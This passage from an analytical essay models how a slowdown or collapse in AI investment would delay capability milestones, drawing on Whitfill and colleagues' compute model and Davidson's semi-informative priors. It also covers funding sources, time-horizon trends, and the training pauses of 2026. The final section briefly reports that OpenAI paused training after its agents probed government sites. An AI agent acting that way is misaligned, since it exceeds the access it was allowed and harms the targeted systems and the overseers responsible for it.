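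This rule assumes that algorithms adjust to a slowdown at once. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment would take time, but ignore the transition because it is short when compute grows fast. It is longer after a collapse, so the last column of the table recalculates each case with gradual adjustment, setting λ and β to 1.

| Path of compute | Time to the milestone, simple rule | Time to the milestone, gradual adjustment |
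|---|---|---|
| Fourfold growth a year continues | 20 months | 20 months |
| Growth slows to twofold a year | 40 months | 35 months |
| Spending stays flat for two years, then fourfold growth returns | 38 months | 37 months |
| Spending stays flat for good | 80 months | 59 months |
| Spending halves at once, then stays flat | 104 months | 81 months |

The calculation for permanently flat spending shows where the difference comes from. In this example, three doublings of the time horizon need four doublings of effective compute, so five need 6.67 doublings, or a factor of 102. When training compute has grown by a factor x, the algorithms have improved by a factor 1 + 4(x − 1), because they were improving four times as fast as compute now grows. The milestone therefore arrives when

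x · (4x − 3) = 102

which gives x = 5.4. At one doubling every 24 months, that takes 59 months. Algorithms keep improving for years on the computers that researchers already have, which the simple rule leaves out.

A two-year freeze causes a delay of about a year and a half in both columns, because compute then resumes its old growth rate but stays below the level it would have reached without the freeze.

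### Counting effort instead of years

Tom Davidson proposed a different kind of model, called semi-informative priors, in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson treats the search for human-level AI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts by giving the first trial a chance of 1/m. After n failures, the chance for the next trial falls to 1/(m + n), and the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is

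1 − (m + n − 1) / (m + n + k − 1)

A trial can be defined as a calendar year or as a given percentage increase in research effort or in compute. A funding cut affects the forecast only if trials are defined by effort or compute.

For example, suppose each doubling of compute is a trial, m is 10, and 30 doublings have passed without success. If compute doubles every six months, the next decade contains 20 trials and the chance of success is 1 − 39/59 = 34%. If growth halves, the decade contains ten trials and the chance is 1 − 39/49 = 20%. A forecaster who treated each calendar year as a trial would count ten trials in both cases and give the same answer.

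Davidson's method and Whitfill and colleagues' model both make progress depend on inputs. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fall in spending delays a specific milestone, while in Davidson's method it lowers the probability of success within a period. Davidson's method is cautious because it deliberately ignores how capable AI systems already are. A review that Grace and colleagues cite puts the method's median date for advanced AI after 2100. Recent progress makes that date hard to believe, but the direction and rough size of a slowdown's effect are still of interest.

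### What has changed since the earlier winters, and since the model

In the 1970s and 1980s, a few officials at DARPA or the Science Research Council could take away most of a laboratory's money. Technology companies, their customers and private investors now provide most of the money for frontier AI. A government that cut its AI grants would hurt universities, and eventually the supply of trained researchers, but would hardly affect the largest training runs.

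Spending plans have also grown since November 2025. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026). These budgets include data centres for serving customers as well as for research, so they cannot simply replace OpenAI's projections in the model, but they make a slowdown before 2028 look less likely, unless investors change their minds.

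Time horizons have been growing faster too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

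A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. At the faster pace of four months per doubling, those doublings would take about 14 months, so the time horizon would reach one month in 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear. The slowdown would delay later, harder milestones instead.

The speedup in time horizons also raises a doubt about the model's assumption that their growth is proportional to growth in compute. The assumption still holds if time horizons sped up because developers' compute did. But if better training methods caused the speedup while compute grew at its usual rate, compute was driving only part of the progress, and a cut in spending would slow it by less than the model implies.

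### The case for a long delay after a collapse

An investment collapse would delay AI much more than the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied. In the worked example, permanently halving spending adds five to seven years to the wait for a milestone that was 20 months away. The doublings that come from buying more chips would stop.

The funders could also all leave at once, as nearly happened in American machine translation after 1966. The companies that pay for AI depend on the same expectations about its profits. If investors decided that AI would not earn enough, they would probably decide this about all the leading developers within a few months.

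Chips might then also improve more slowly. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, earned $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Without those sales, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop better AI chips. The most advanced AI chips currently have no other market of comparable size, so an overhang would build up more slowly than it did when video-game players paid for the hardware. If the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years instead of every two, the delay in the worked example would be longer still.

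### The case for a short delay

The table assumes that a developer's compute falls with its spending, but data centres built in 2025 and 2026 could run for years after new construction stopped. If their owners went bankrupt, somebody would buy the equipment cheaply.

Developers could also protect the most important work. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments take most of the rest. If the total fell from 100 units to 50, the company could still double its training from 10 units to 20 by cutting everything else from 90 units to 30. With fewer experiments, algorithms would improve more slowly, so this could sustain progress for a year or two but not indefinitely.

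AI companies now have paying customers, unlike the laboratories of the 1970s. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had annualized revenue of nearly $70 billion. That much revenue could pay for a lot of research even if investors stopped investing. But the revenue might fall in the same crisis, because some of the customers are start-ups that depend on investors. Foreign governments and companies might also continue spending if the collapse were mainly American.

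The length of the delay depends mostly on how close the milestone is when spending falls. If a system is already in training when the money disappears, its developer will probably finish it. Developers might also use existing computers to reach a milestone six months away before a two-year freeze ended. AI that could do much of its own research would shorten the delay further, though it would also need compute for its experiments.

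If investment stalls for two years and then resumes its growth, a delay of one to two years seems reasonable for a milestone about 20 months away on the current trend. If spending halves and never recovers, a delay of three to seven years is more plausible. It would be as short as three years only if developers kept most existing chips running, and as long as seven only if compute fell as fast as spending. Both estimates would be too high if AI began to speed up AI research substantially.

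### The training pauses of 2026

Developers also paused some training in 2026 for reasons other than a lack of money. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It announced a broader pause in late September after further safety incidents, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

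These companies paused work without cutting funding, and could use their staff and computers for other research in the meantime. If everything at a company had stopped for two weeks, its next system would have come about two weeks late, which is an eighth of a four-month doubling time. The pauses are therefore no evidence of what would happen if the companies had to dismiss researchers or cancel chip orders. A long pause could even leave a developer with more computing power than it had at the start, because suppliers would keep delivering chips it had already ordered.
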